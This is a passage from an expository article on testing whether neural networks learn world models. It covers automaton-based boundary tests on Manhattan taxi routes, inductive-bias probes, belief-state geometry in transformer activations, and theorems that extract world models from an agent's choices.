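Vafa and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to a seemingly much weaker one, that the network gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right after every valid history. Recovery implies the second condition because a single token is also a continuation. Conversely, the automaton allows a longer continuation if each token in turn is legal, and the network can generate it if each token in turn has a probability above zero. If they agree at every step, they agree on the whole continuation.

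Tests that look only one token ahead are therefore enough for a perfect network, but the equivalence does not hold for real networks, which make mistakes. It therefore does not justify the usual behavioural check on networks trained on games, which counts how often the network's most likely next token is legal.

### Almost always legal, with no idea of the state

To show how badly it fails otherwise, Vafa and colleagues invented a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full.

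A model that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet it can score almost perfectly on a test that counts legal moves. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, it can have 1,001 heights, from empty to full, and a move there is illegal only when the column is full. The share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and on all of these the model's guess is certain to be legal.

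In the four-room example, a model can likewise pass a weak test without tracking the room. If it always assigns a probability of one half each to R and L, and zero to the bell (B), it never makes an illegal move. It violates the exact condition because it omits B in room 0, but a test that checks only the most likely token would not detect this.

### Continuations that separate two states

The remedy comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a language if and only if the number of groups of equivalent histories is finite. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, so for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

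That continuation may be long. Even rooms 1 and 3 need two tokens, LB or RB, to separate them.

The *Myhill-Nerode interior* of two states is the set of continuations that are legal from both. The *boundary* of one state against another is the set of continuations that are legal from the first but become illegal from the second at their last token. For rooms 1 and 3, every string of Rs and Ls is in the interior. Two walkers who start in these rooms and make the same moves stay two rooms apart, so at most one can ring the bell. The boundary of room 1 against room 3 therefore consists of every string of moves that leads from room 1 to room 0, followed by B. It contains LB, four strings of four tokens (RRRB, RLLB, LRLB and LLRB), sixteen of six tokens, and so on.

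The interior can be enormous, and a test of single tokens examines only its shortest sequences. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that are legal on both, although four moves are enough to tell the boards apart.

A network has a boundary of its own. For two histories, it contains the shortest continuations that the network accepts after the first and rejects after the second. The test compares this with the true boundary in two ways:

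- *Boundary recall* is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- *Boundary precision* is the share of the network's boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

*Sequence distinction* applies precision and recall to pairs of histories that end in different states. *Sequence compression* applies only precision, to pairs that end in the same state. The true boundary between two such histories is empty, so recall is undefined and any continuation in the network's boundary is a mistake. Each pair gets a precision of 1 if the network's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

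The model that outputs only R and L accepts the same continuations after every history, so its compression is perfect but its distinction recall is zero. The uniform guesser at Connect-4 also has zero distinction recall.

Suppose a better model tracks whether the room number is odd or even and allows the bell in every even room. Its compression is still perfect. It separates every odd room from every even one with full recall, but its recall is zero for the pair 0 and 2 and the pair 1 and 3. Four of the six pairs contain one odd and one even room, so its average distinction recall is 2/3. The model also loses precision when it uses RRB to separate room 0 from room 1. From room 0, that continuation leads to room 2, where there is no bell.

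### A city from its taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to a street map of Manhattan. They took the pickup and dropoff points from records of taxi rides in early 2014 and placed them on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination, a compass direction for each step, and an end marker, but does not name the intersections in between. Because the ride must end at its destination, the state consists of both the current intersection and the destination, giving about 21 million states.

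They built one training set of 2.9 million sequences containing the shortest route for each ride, a second of 31 million shortest routes computed with random amounts of traffic on the streets, and a third of 91 million random walks. They trained transformers of 89.3 million and 1.5 billion parameters on each set and kept the one that performed better on new data, which was the smaller model for the first set and the larger model for the other two.

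The networks produced a legal route between 96% and 99% of the time when given origins and destinations outside the training set. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

| Training routes | Most likely token legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
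| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks score very well on the older measures in the first two columns, but the two trained on shortest routes do badly on everything else. The network trained on random walks separates different states almost perfectly. Yet for half of the states, it accepts some continuation after one history and rejects it after another that ends in the same state. Its compression is perfect when the test covers only one token ahead. For the network trained on shortest routes, compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

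To see what map would fit the random-walk network's routes, Vafa and colleagues had the network generate a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and uses real streets wherever a route is legal. When a route makes an illegal move, the algorithm adds a street of at most half a mile, choosing the one that lets the route continue as long as possible. The resulting map has streets that point east but are labelled northwest, and streets that would have to pass over others.

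As a control, the researchers tested whether a network with the right map could produce the strange one by occasionally writing down a wrong direction. They took legal routes and changed random directions in some of them, matching the number of routes the network had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, which rules out random transcription errors. But the strange map is still compatible with a network that has a mostly correct map and sometimes tracks its position wrongly. After a random transcription error, the rest of the route still fits the true position. If the network briefly acts as if it were elsewhere, as Beckmann and colleagues found, the directions that follow fit that other place, and the algorithm has to draw a false street to reach it.

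The detour experiment matters more in practice. While a network generated a route, the researchers replaced each of its turns, with a fixed probability, with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that were legal throughout.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
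| Shortest with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Replacing a random legal turn with the one the network ranked lowest reduced the last figure from 0.74 to 0.51. The networks with poor distinction scores are the ones that fail after a few detours, and Vafa and colleagues take this as support for their metrics.

### How much depends on the threshold and the data

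One reason to be careful with the individual scores is that they depend on a probability threshold. A trained network gives almost every token some probability above zero, so without a threshold it would count as accepting almost every token. Vafa and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01. Suppose a network for the four rooms gives the bell a probability of 0.012 after R R and 0.008 after L L. Both histories end in room 2 and the two forecasts are nearly the same, but the bell counts as accepted only after R R.

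For the random-walk network, the choice matters a great deal. These scores come from a smaller run than the main results.

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of their networks coherent, and that other rules for accepting tokens give the same result. This is correct if coherence requires a perfect score on everything. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk network comes much closer to recovering the city than one would expect from its headline score of 0.50.

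Compression is also an all-or-nothing score, in which a single rejected token counts as failure. Checking every continuation is impossible, so the researchers sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one history and check whether it accepts each of their tokens after the other. If the continuations had 40 tokens each, the network would have to accept all 1,200 tokens. Rejecting one token in 1,700, independently each time, would be enough to bring the score down to about one half.

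Rare slips are a poor explanation for the failures of the network trained on shortest routes. Its compression precision was 0.14 with 10 sampled continuations and 0.10 with 30. If the failures were independent slips, tripling the number of continuations would have reduced the score to 0.14³, or about 0.003. Since it fell only to 0.10, the failures must be concentrated in certain pairs of histories, most of which fail within the first few continuations.

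But part of this network's low distinction recall could come from learning the drivers' habits too well. A shortest route never turns away from its destination, even where such a turn is legal. If walkers in the four rooms always took the shortest way to the bell, they would always go L from room 1. A network that predicted them perfectly would give R a probability of zero there, and so it would fail to recover an automaton in which R is legal. The detours have the same problem, because they put the network in situations that its training data never contained.

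The random walks give a fairer test of whether a network can recover the whole automaton than data that follow a narrower rule, because they contain turns in every legal direction. A navigation system is supposed to cope with a closed road, which is a good reason to want a network that has recovered the whole automaton but a weaker reason to expect one from the narrower data.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test on the random walks. They trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because they found that performance had not settled after one. Their standard transformer reached a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of its routes were legal with 75% detours. Some of the original failure may therefore have been due to unfinished training, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

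Teoh and colleagues also trained networks with additional objectives. Their own method, which trains the network to predict its next internal state, did best, with 0.71 on compression and 95% of routes legal under detours. A network trained to predict several future tokens also reached 95%, but scored only 0.64 on compression. Another multi-token method scored 0.32 on compression, half the standard transformer's score, yet 87% of its routes were legal under detours, slightly more than the standard transformer's. So a network can score lower on compression and still be more robust to detours, although the two seemed to go together in 2024.

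### Seating three people

Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to language models from 2023 and 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it leaves at least one arrangement possible. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" lead to the same state as "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3".

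The researchers had no access to token probabilities, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible and let it reason before answering. A model failed on compression if its answers for two descriptions of the same state differed on any of five statements.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Among the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the highest compression precision, at 0.53, and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57.

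If a model judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, its two answers would agree on about 73% of statements. They would agree on all five statements about 21% of the time, which is GPT-4's score. This is still surprisingly poor for a model that solved every complete puzzle, but it suggests frequent mistakes with partial information, a less serious failure than having no consistent picture of the seats four times out of five. These results are historical, and there is no good reason to extend them to later models.

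### What correct behaviour leaves open

Li and colleagues name the 2024 paper as an example of the approach they do not share, and their objection about lookup tables applies to it. A table listing every history of up to twenty tokens for the four rooms would score perfectly on compression and distinction in any test within that length, although it would store the answers for R R and L L separately.

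A lookup table is not a realistic explanation of success in Manhattan, because with two ways out of a typical intersection, there are about 10¹⁵ routes of 50 steps from a single starting point. But other mechanisms could also produce correct behaviour on the histories an experimenter happens to test.

Failing the compression test is ambiguous as well. If a network has an exact, causally complete model of the state, its output depends only on the state, and its compression is perfect at any threshold. Poor compression therefore rules out such a model, but not one that is causal but inexact or incomplete. The random-walk network has a probe accuracy of 99% and a compression precision of 0.50, and Beckmann and colleagues could redirect it by changing the encoded intersection. These results are compatible if the network uses the intersection but its output also depends on other things, including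 noise in the encoding.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) makes the same comparison inside the network. It measures compression by how much the sets of active neurons overlap after two prompts that lead to the same state. It measures distinction as one minus the overlap for two prompts that lead to different states. This method looks for the state in the activations without fitting a probe, but it requires access to those activations, whereas the behavioural comparison works with any system that produces output.

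### Learning a new task from a few examples

The 2025 test partly answers the objection about tables. It concerns foundation models, which are networks trained on a large body of data and then adapted to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues argue that such a network should be judged as a learner. When a few examples leave the answer open, every learner tends to favour some kinds of function over others, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. Just as a physicist who has learned mechanics will generalise from a handful of measurements in a way that respects mass and distance, a network that has learned the rooms should generalise in a way that respects them.

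For a finite state space, the test begins by giving each state a label of 0 or 1 at random. In one round, rooms 0 and 3 might get a 1 and rooms 1 and 2 a 0. The experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the network on a small set of histories with these labels, then records its predictions for other histories. The next round starts again from the original network, with new labels. After many rounds, the experimenter calculates two quantities:

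- R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two histories ending in the same state get the same prediction.
- D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the probability that two histories ending in different states get different predictions.

A table with one entry per history would do badly, because the labels in the small dataset would affect only the entries for the histories in that dataset. If the other entries all gave the same answer, D-IB would be zero, and if they gave arbitrary answers, R-IB would be no better than chance. In this respect the test resembles fitting a probe on some histories and checking it on others, except that the whole network adapts.

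The raw quantities are easy to misread because, when the labels are random, two different states have the same label half the time, so even a perfect learner should give them the same prediction half the time.

| Learner | Same state: predictions agree | Different states: predictions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the state and its label | 100% | 50% |
| Always gives the same answer | 100% | 0% |
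| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |

A random guesser therefore gets the same raw D-IB as a perfect learner, so D-IB is informative only alongside R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores, but they describe the scale inconsistently. In the caption to their results, they define 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. In their appendix, they define 0 as perfect and 1 as random guessing, but then add that larger values indicate a stronger bias towards the state.

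The published scores make sense if R-IB is scaled from 0 at 50% agreement to 1 at 100%, and D-IB from 0 when predictions never differ to 1 when they differ half the time. Several R-IB scores are below 0.5. If these were raw probabilities, histories in the same state would have received opposite predictions more often than not, which is hard to believe.

### Positions on a line

The simplest world in the 2025 paper is a line with two to five positions. The walker starts at position 1. R moves it up, L moves it down, and a third token leaves it in place. Moves off either end are illegal, and all legal tokens are equally likely.

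Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer and four other kinds of network to predict the next token. The other four were a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM (which has a more elaborate memory), and two newer designs, Mamba and Mamba-2. These four carry a fixed number of stored values from one token to the next. On a line with five positions, the token each network rated most likely was always legal.

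The researchers then ran the test with 100 sets of labels and 100 histories in each set. Because there were only five positions, a learner that used the position would see each label many times. For comparison, they ran the same test on networks that started from random weights.

| Network, five positions | R-IB untrained | R-IB trained | D-IB untrained | D-IB trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
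| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |

If the scale means what it probably does, the trained transformer gave the same prediction to two histories ending in the same position about 74% of the time, and the LSTM about 89%. A learner that used the position would do so every time. All the networks scored high with few positions, and their scores fell as the number of positions grew. The transformer scored lowest throughout, which is consistent with transformers having less need for a compact summary of earlier tokens.

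Training on next tokens made every network's predictions follow the state more closely. The authors emphasise how far the scores remain from perfect, but the improvement over untrained networks is also evidence that the trained networks learned something relevant. The untrained networks' high D-IB scores are weak evidence that they track the state, since erratic predictions would also produce high scores.

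When the transformer had to generalise from a few labels, it often relied on something other than the walker's position. This shortfall is more striking because the position is easy to compute. Illegal moves never occur, so the position is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. As with the endless line of rooms, a linear readout of it would not even count as learned in Li and colleagues' sense.

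Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states by their legal next tokens. With five positions, this would merge positions 2, 3 and 4, where all three tokens are legal. They compared D-IB for pairs of positions with the same legal tokens and pairs with different ones. For every network, D-IB was lower when the legal tokens were the same. The transformer scored 0.626 for those pairs and 0.710 for the others, and Mamba scored 0.764 and 0.933.

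One would expect this from next-token training, but on the line it could have another explanation. Pairs from the middle group are on average 1⅓ steps apart, while the other pairs are about 2⅓ steps apart, so a network that merely confused nearby positions could show the same gap. The four rooms would be a better test, because rooms 1 and 3 have the same legal tokens but lie opposite each other, while room 0 is next to both and has different legal tokens.

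*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for grouping histories by their next token. In a simplified, linear approximation of training, next-token prediction mainly makes the activations of histories that share the next token more similar, and tends to keep those of histories with different next tokens apart. Training on several future tokens also makes activations more similar for histories that share a later token. In experiments on small random graphs, the average similarity of activations for routes with the same goal and the same next position rose from 0.29 with next-token training to 0.44 when the network predicted four tokens.

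A model that learns to compress histories can also blur states that should stay distinct. Zhong and colleagues trained a tiny model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it gave more weight to a move from A to D, which never occurs. C and D have the same future, but A and B do not, and the model had begun to treat A and B alike.

Scores on the inductive bias probe depend on fine-tuning choices, a problem similar to that of choosing a threshold. On Othello, going from 10 to 500 labelled examples lowered the transformer's R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578 and raised its D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853. A network fine-tuned on only 10 examples may mostly repeat one answer, which raises R-IB, while one given more may fit the individual histories. A low score therefore reflects both the network and how it was fine-tuned. The general form of the test also covers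 continuous states, by comparing the network with a learner that has direct access to the true state. In this form, a transformer that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly showed little bias towards Newtonian mechanics.

### The experimenter has to know the world

Both tests require the experimenter to supply the state space. To find histories that should be treated alike, the experimenter has to know which state each one leads to and, for the 2024 test, which continuations are legal there. This is possible for board games, street maps and seating plans, but nobody can list the legal continuations for the writer's mood in a review. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit in both papers. Researchers can compare several candidate state spaces, as Vafa and colleagues did with the legal-token groups, but the tests do not identify which one a network uses.

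The 2024 test also ignores every difference that affects only probabilities. Suppose again that the walker tends to keep going in the direction of its last move. After both L R and R L, it is in room 0 and the same continuations are legal, but R is the more likely next move after L R, and L after R L. The last direction is therefore part of the latent state, because it helps determine what happens next. Yet both histories lead to the same state of the automaton, and the test requires only that a network accept the same continuations after both. In many hidden Markov models, every symbol is possible in every state. All histories then have the same legal continuations, so a model that accepts everything would recover the automaton even if its forecasts were poor.

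## The dynamical view: a state must also be updated correctly

The probabilities that the automaton test ignores matter most when the state is uncertain, because an observer must then revise an estimate of it after every new observation. Some researchers conclude that a correct snapshot of the state is not enough evidence of a world model. A mild version of this view replaces the state with a probability distribution over states. A more demanding version also requires the network to predict how the state changes, including in response to actions.

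### When nobody knows the room

Suppose we can't see or hear the walker's steps. At each moment we hear either silence or the bell, which now always rings when the walker is in room 0. Between one moment and the next, the walker moves up or down one room with equal probability. The walker starts in each room with probability 1/4.

If we hear silence, the walker can't be in room 0. The other three rooms were equally likely, so the belief state, which lists the probabilities of rooms 0 to 3, becomes (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Then the walker takes a step. It can enter room 0 from room 1 or room 3, each with probability 1/3 × 1/2, so room 0 now has probability 1/3. The same calculation for the other rooms gives (1/3, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6). A second silence rules out room 0 again, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 2/3, gives (0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

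From this starting point, only five beliefs can occur after a sound.

| Heard so far | Belief over rooms 0, 1, 2, 3 | Probability that the next sound is the bell |
|---|---|---|
| silence | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| silence, silence | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| bell | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| bell, silence | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| bell, silence, silence | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

A network that kept only the most likely room would predict badly. After two silences it would keep only room 2. The walker can't reach room 0 from there in one step, so the network would give the bell a probability of zero instead of 1/4. A probe that predicts the room is also hard to score. After two silences even an ideal observer names the right room only half the time, so 50% accuracy there might be the best possible.

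The rule about histories that end in the same state also needs correcting. A network should treat histories alike when they lead to the same belief. The walker may be in room 2 after one silence or after two, but the correct forecasts differ, so the network should distinguish these histories. One silence and three silences lead to the same belief, whatever room the walker is in, so the network should treat them alike.

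We can write each update as a single equation. Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. Let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a walker in room i moves to room j and that we then hear x. The new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of hearing x. This is Bayes' rule for a hidden Markov model. To use it, an observer needs to know the rules of the world, which T contains, and must also keep track of the evidence so far.

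### Defining the state by its futures

In this variant, the belief over rooms contains more information than prediction requires. The walker always moves from room 0 or room 2 to room 1 or room 3, with equal probability, and from room 1 or room 3 back to room 0 or room 2. The future depends only on whether the room number is odd or even, so no sequence of later sounds can distinguish room 0 from room 2.

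We can replace the belief over rooms with a single number, p, the probability that the next sound is the bell. If the bell rings, the next p is 0. If we hear silence, the next p is (1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)). Starting from 1/4, repeated silences give 1/3, 1/4, 1/3 and so on, as in the table. We can update p from the sounds alone and use it to predict everything we could predict from the belief over rooms.

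Researchers in reinforcement learning call this approach a *predictive-state representation*. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces it to papers by Littman and colleagues in 2001 and Singh and colleagues in 2004, which define a state by what it predicts instead of assuming a hidden variable. This helps when nobody can list the hidden states in advance, which is a difficulty for the behavioural tests. But it also means that even if a network tracks p perfectly, an experiment on sounds gives no evidence that the network represents a ring of four rooms, because a world with only an odd state and an even state would produce the same sounds.

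A state can also be used to make choices. Suppose someone pays us to say correctly whether the walker is in room 0 or room 2. The right answer is room 0 after a bell and room 2 after a bell and two silences, even though the forecasts of later sounds are identical in both cases. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, makes the general point that a state can be sufficient for predicting observations and still omit distinctions that matter for rewards. An exact belief over the true states supports both prediction and choice if the rules for transitions, observations and rewards are also known.

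### A fractal in the activations

Bayes' rule allows a more precise prediction about activations than "a probe will find the state". *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested such a prediction with small hidden Markov models, for which the correct belief can be calculated after every sequence of tokens. It checked whether a transformer trained to predict the next token arranged its activations in the same pattern as these beliefs. The residual stream is the set of activations passed from one layer to the next.

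Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and emits one of three tokens at each step. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The four-room variant produces only five beliefs, but the points for Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

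Shai and colleagues recorded 64 activations per token at the last layer and labelled each set with the correct belief. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of activations that best matched these labels. The fractal appeared when they plotted these sums.

A regression with 64 inputs can overfit, so the researchers ran two controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which kept the fractal shape but broke its connection to the tokens, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the fractal still appeared, with similar error. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved.

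Mess3 is a weaker test of whether the network encodes more than it needs to predict the next token. The correct next-token probabilities are always a linear function of the belief, and in Mess3 one can also recover the belief from these probabilities, so a good next-token predictor has to provide enough information to draw the fractal. In Li and colleagues' terms, the belief is readable but not emergent.

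The second process, Random-Random-XOR, avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who joins partway through has to work out the position in this cycle as well as the bits that matter. There are 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next token.

For this process, no single layer, including the last, contained the full belief. The regression succeeded only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore retained distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token.

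Shai and colleagues explain why the last layer can lack some distinctions between beliefs. Two beliefs with the same next-token forecast may lead to different forecasts later, so the network benefits from keeping them apart somewhere. The last layer only has to produce the next-token forecast, so it can merge them. If it does, an experimenter who probed only this layer would wrongly conclude that the network did not represent the full belief.

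Combining layers also gives the regression more weights to adjust, and the paper describes shuffling and cross-validation only for Mess3. But the regression error for Random-Random-XOR also fell as the network's predictions improved, which extra weights alone would not explain. Good prediction does not require a linear encoding. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without one. The linear pattern is therefore a finding about what training tends to produce.

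The experiments show correct beliefs after each token, but they don't show how the network gets from one belief to the next. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule uses the previous belief and one new token, whereas a transformer could calculate each belief afresh from all the tokens so far. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) develops a theory of how attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens, modifies the ideal Bayesian updates.

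The work is also limited to small processes, with three to five states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold only a compressed version. Shai and Riechers have since extended this work to in-context learning, where a network has to infer both which process it is reading and that process's current state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for such geometry in large language models.

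*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves towards more realistic data by planting a variable with eight states in ordinary-looking text. The researchers calculated an ideal observer's belief at each token and fitted a linear map from the trained network's activations to that belief on 4,000 documents. On 1,000 others, the map recovered the belief, though it was noisier than the ideal one. The activations of one comparison network fitted the belief poorly but still revealed the current state more often than chance. Scoring a probe only on the state would not have revealed this poor fit.

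### Definitions that include actions

Predicting what an action would change requires more than a belief about the present, so several definitions of "world model" from 2026 include actions.

Kim's definition requires a network to summarise aspects of the world beyond the current observation. This summary must change in a way that helps predict later states or observations, and when an agent acts, the summary must reflect the consequences of the action. In symbols, a function φ turns the history h into a state z = φ(h), and a learned rule gives the probabilities of the next state from z and the action. The definition covers networks with a recurrent state, models of separate interacting objects, and systems with long-term memory. It excludes encoders that describe a single image and generators that produce plausible output without a stable internal state. Language models that reason in their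 activations count only if those activations represent an external world as it changes.

*WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou et al., 2026) defines a narrower class, the generative world model, which maintains a persistent state that both actions and new observations change. An intervention must affect later predictions, so if a user moves a cup and the camera turns away and back, the cup should be in its new place. Video generators that don't maintain and update such a state fall outside the definition, however realistic their output.

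*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, defines a world model as a compressed model of how states change in the physical world, built with finite computing power. The team assumes that an agent sees only part of that world and updates a belief about the rest. It regards generation and simulation as uses of a good compressed representation rather than its purpose. Taken literally, the definition excludes a network that has learned only Othello, because the rules of a board game are not physical processes.

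| Definition | Central requirement | Example inside | Example outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | a simple map from activations to the state | the sentiment neuron | activations that encode no simple fact about the world |
| Kim | a state that evolves and reflects the results of actions | a recurrent model used for control | an encoder for single images |
| Tian and colleagues | a persistent state that actions and observations revise | an interactive simulator that remembers changes | a video generator with no such state |
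| *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* | a compressed model of physical state changes | a robot's model of moving objects | a network that models only a board game |

Ha and Schmidhuber's driving model readily meets Kim's and Tian and colleagues' requirements, because its memory receives both frames and steering actions. The sentiment neuron meets them less well. It changes as the text continues, but it doesn't predict how a reviewer's mood would change if, for example, someone replaced the broken product.

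These demands can be placed on Jacob Andreas's scale, which runs from look-up tables through maps and orreries to simulators. Li and colleagues ask for a map. Kim and Tian and colleagues ask for an orrery that we can control, so that we can choose R or L and see where the walker goes. A simulator would also let us add a fifth room or move the bell. A network might handle every sequence of moves in the original ring and still be useless for predicting the effects of such changes.

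Whether a network meets the action requirement can depend on how its training data arose. In the four rooms, the network receives the same symbols, R and L, whether the walker drifts at random or a player chooses the moves. Suppose the door from room 1 to room 2 sometimes jams, and the player can see when it is jammed but the network's data doesn't show this. If the player tries R only when the door works, R always succeeds in the records. A network trained on them could predict every record perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone presses R without checking the door. Kim states the general principle that, without further assumptions or interventions, a model of passive observations does not determine what would happen under other actions.

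### A world model extracted from an agent's choices

An agent's ability is another kind of evidence, because an agent may have to learn what its actions do to achieve a wide range of goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for agents that can see the full state of their environment.

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. Its rules must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. Goals require the agent to bring about certain states or actions immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these requirements, or a choice between sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must choose its actions without randomness, and for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least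 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is between 0 and 1.

To see how such an agent's choices reveal what it knows, suppose that R takes the walker from room 0 to room 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise fails, leaving it in room 0. An agent starts in room 2 and can satisfy a goal in either of two ways. If it begins with L, R must then succeed *at most* k times in ten attempts from room 0. If it begins with R, *more than* k of those attempts must succeed.

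With k = 6, the probability of more than six successes is about 65%, so an optimal agent begins with R. With k = 7, the probability of at most seven successes is about 62%, so it begins with L. By changing k and watching for the switch, we can estimate that R succeeds about seven times in ten, without looking inside the agent.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and let P̂ be the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

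|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7, an agent that is at least 90% as successful as possible on goals up to depth 101 determines this probability to within about 0.07. An agent that is only 10% as successful as possible on goals up to depth 10,001 determines it to within about 0.02. Greater depth can therefore compensate for a high failure rate. Rare transitions are harder to determine precisely, because a small absolute error can be large compared with their probability.

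The result requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals it must achieve immediately after its first action while its choices give no useful bound on the transition probabilities. For example, to get from room 0 to room 1 in one step, an agent has to know that R is its best option, but not how often R fails.

In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. The method can therefore be useful under weaker conditions than the proof requires, at least in a small environment.

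### What the theorem leaves open

This result is more informative than the good regulator theorem, whose "model" may be only a rule for choosing actions. But it concerns a different kind of model from the one a probe is used to find. The algorithm estimates a single probability by combining many choices from the agent's *policy* (its choice of action for every goal and history), whereas a probe uses the activations from one run.

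A huge table listing the best action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions as well as a network that plans. We could recover the transition probabilities from the table, even though no entry contains one and looking up an action doesn't involve them. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it doesn't show that a network represents a hidden one.

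Their method has an advantage over probing because the same algorithm works for any suitable agent and needs no labelled states, whereas a probe fitted to labels may do some of the computation itself. But Richens and colleagues grant that if an agent knows its environment well and plans badly, a probe might find knowledge that their algorithm misses.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2, and to environments that agents observe only partly. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

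It works because the goals still refer to the true states. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has made the required attempts by chance, without knowing where it is. It needs the transition probability only to choose the right first move. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the four rooms, "make the bell ring twice" and "enter room 2 twice" are therefore very different tests of knowledge. It remains an open question which transitions one could recover from an agent whose goals refer to observations.

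### Changing the state and letting the network run

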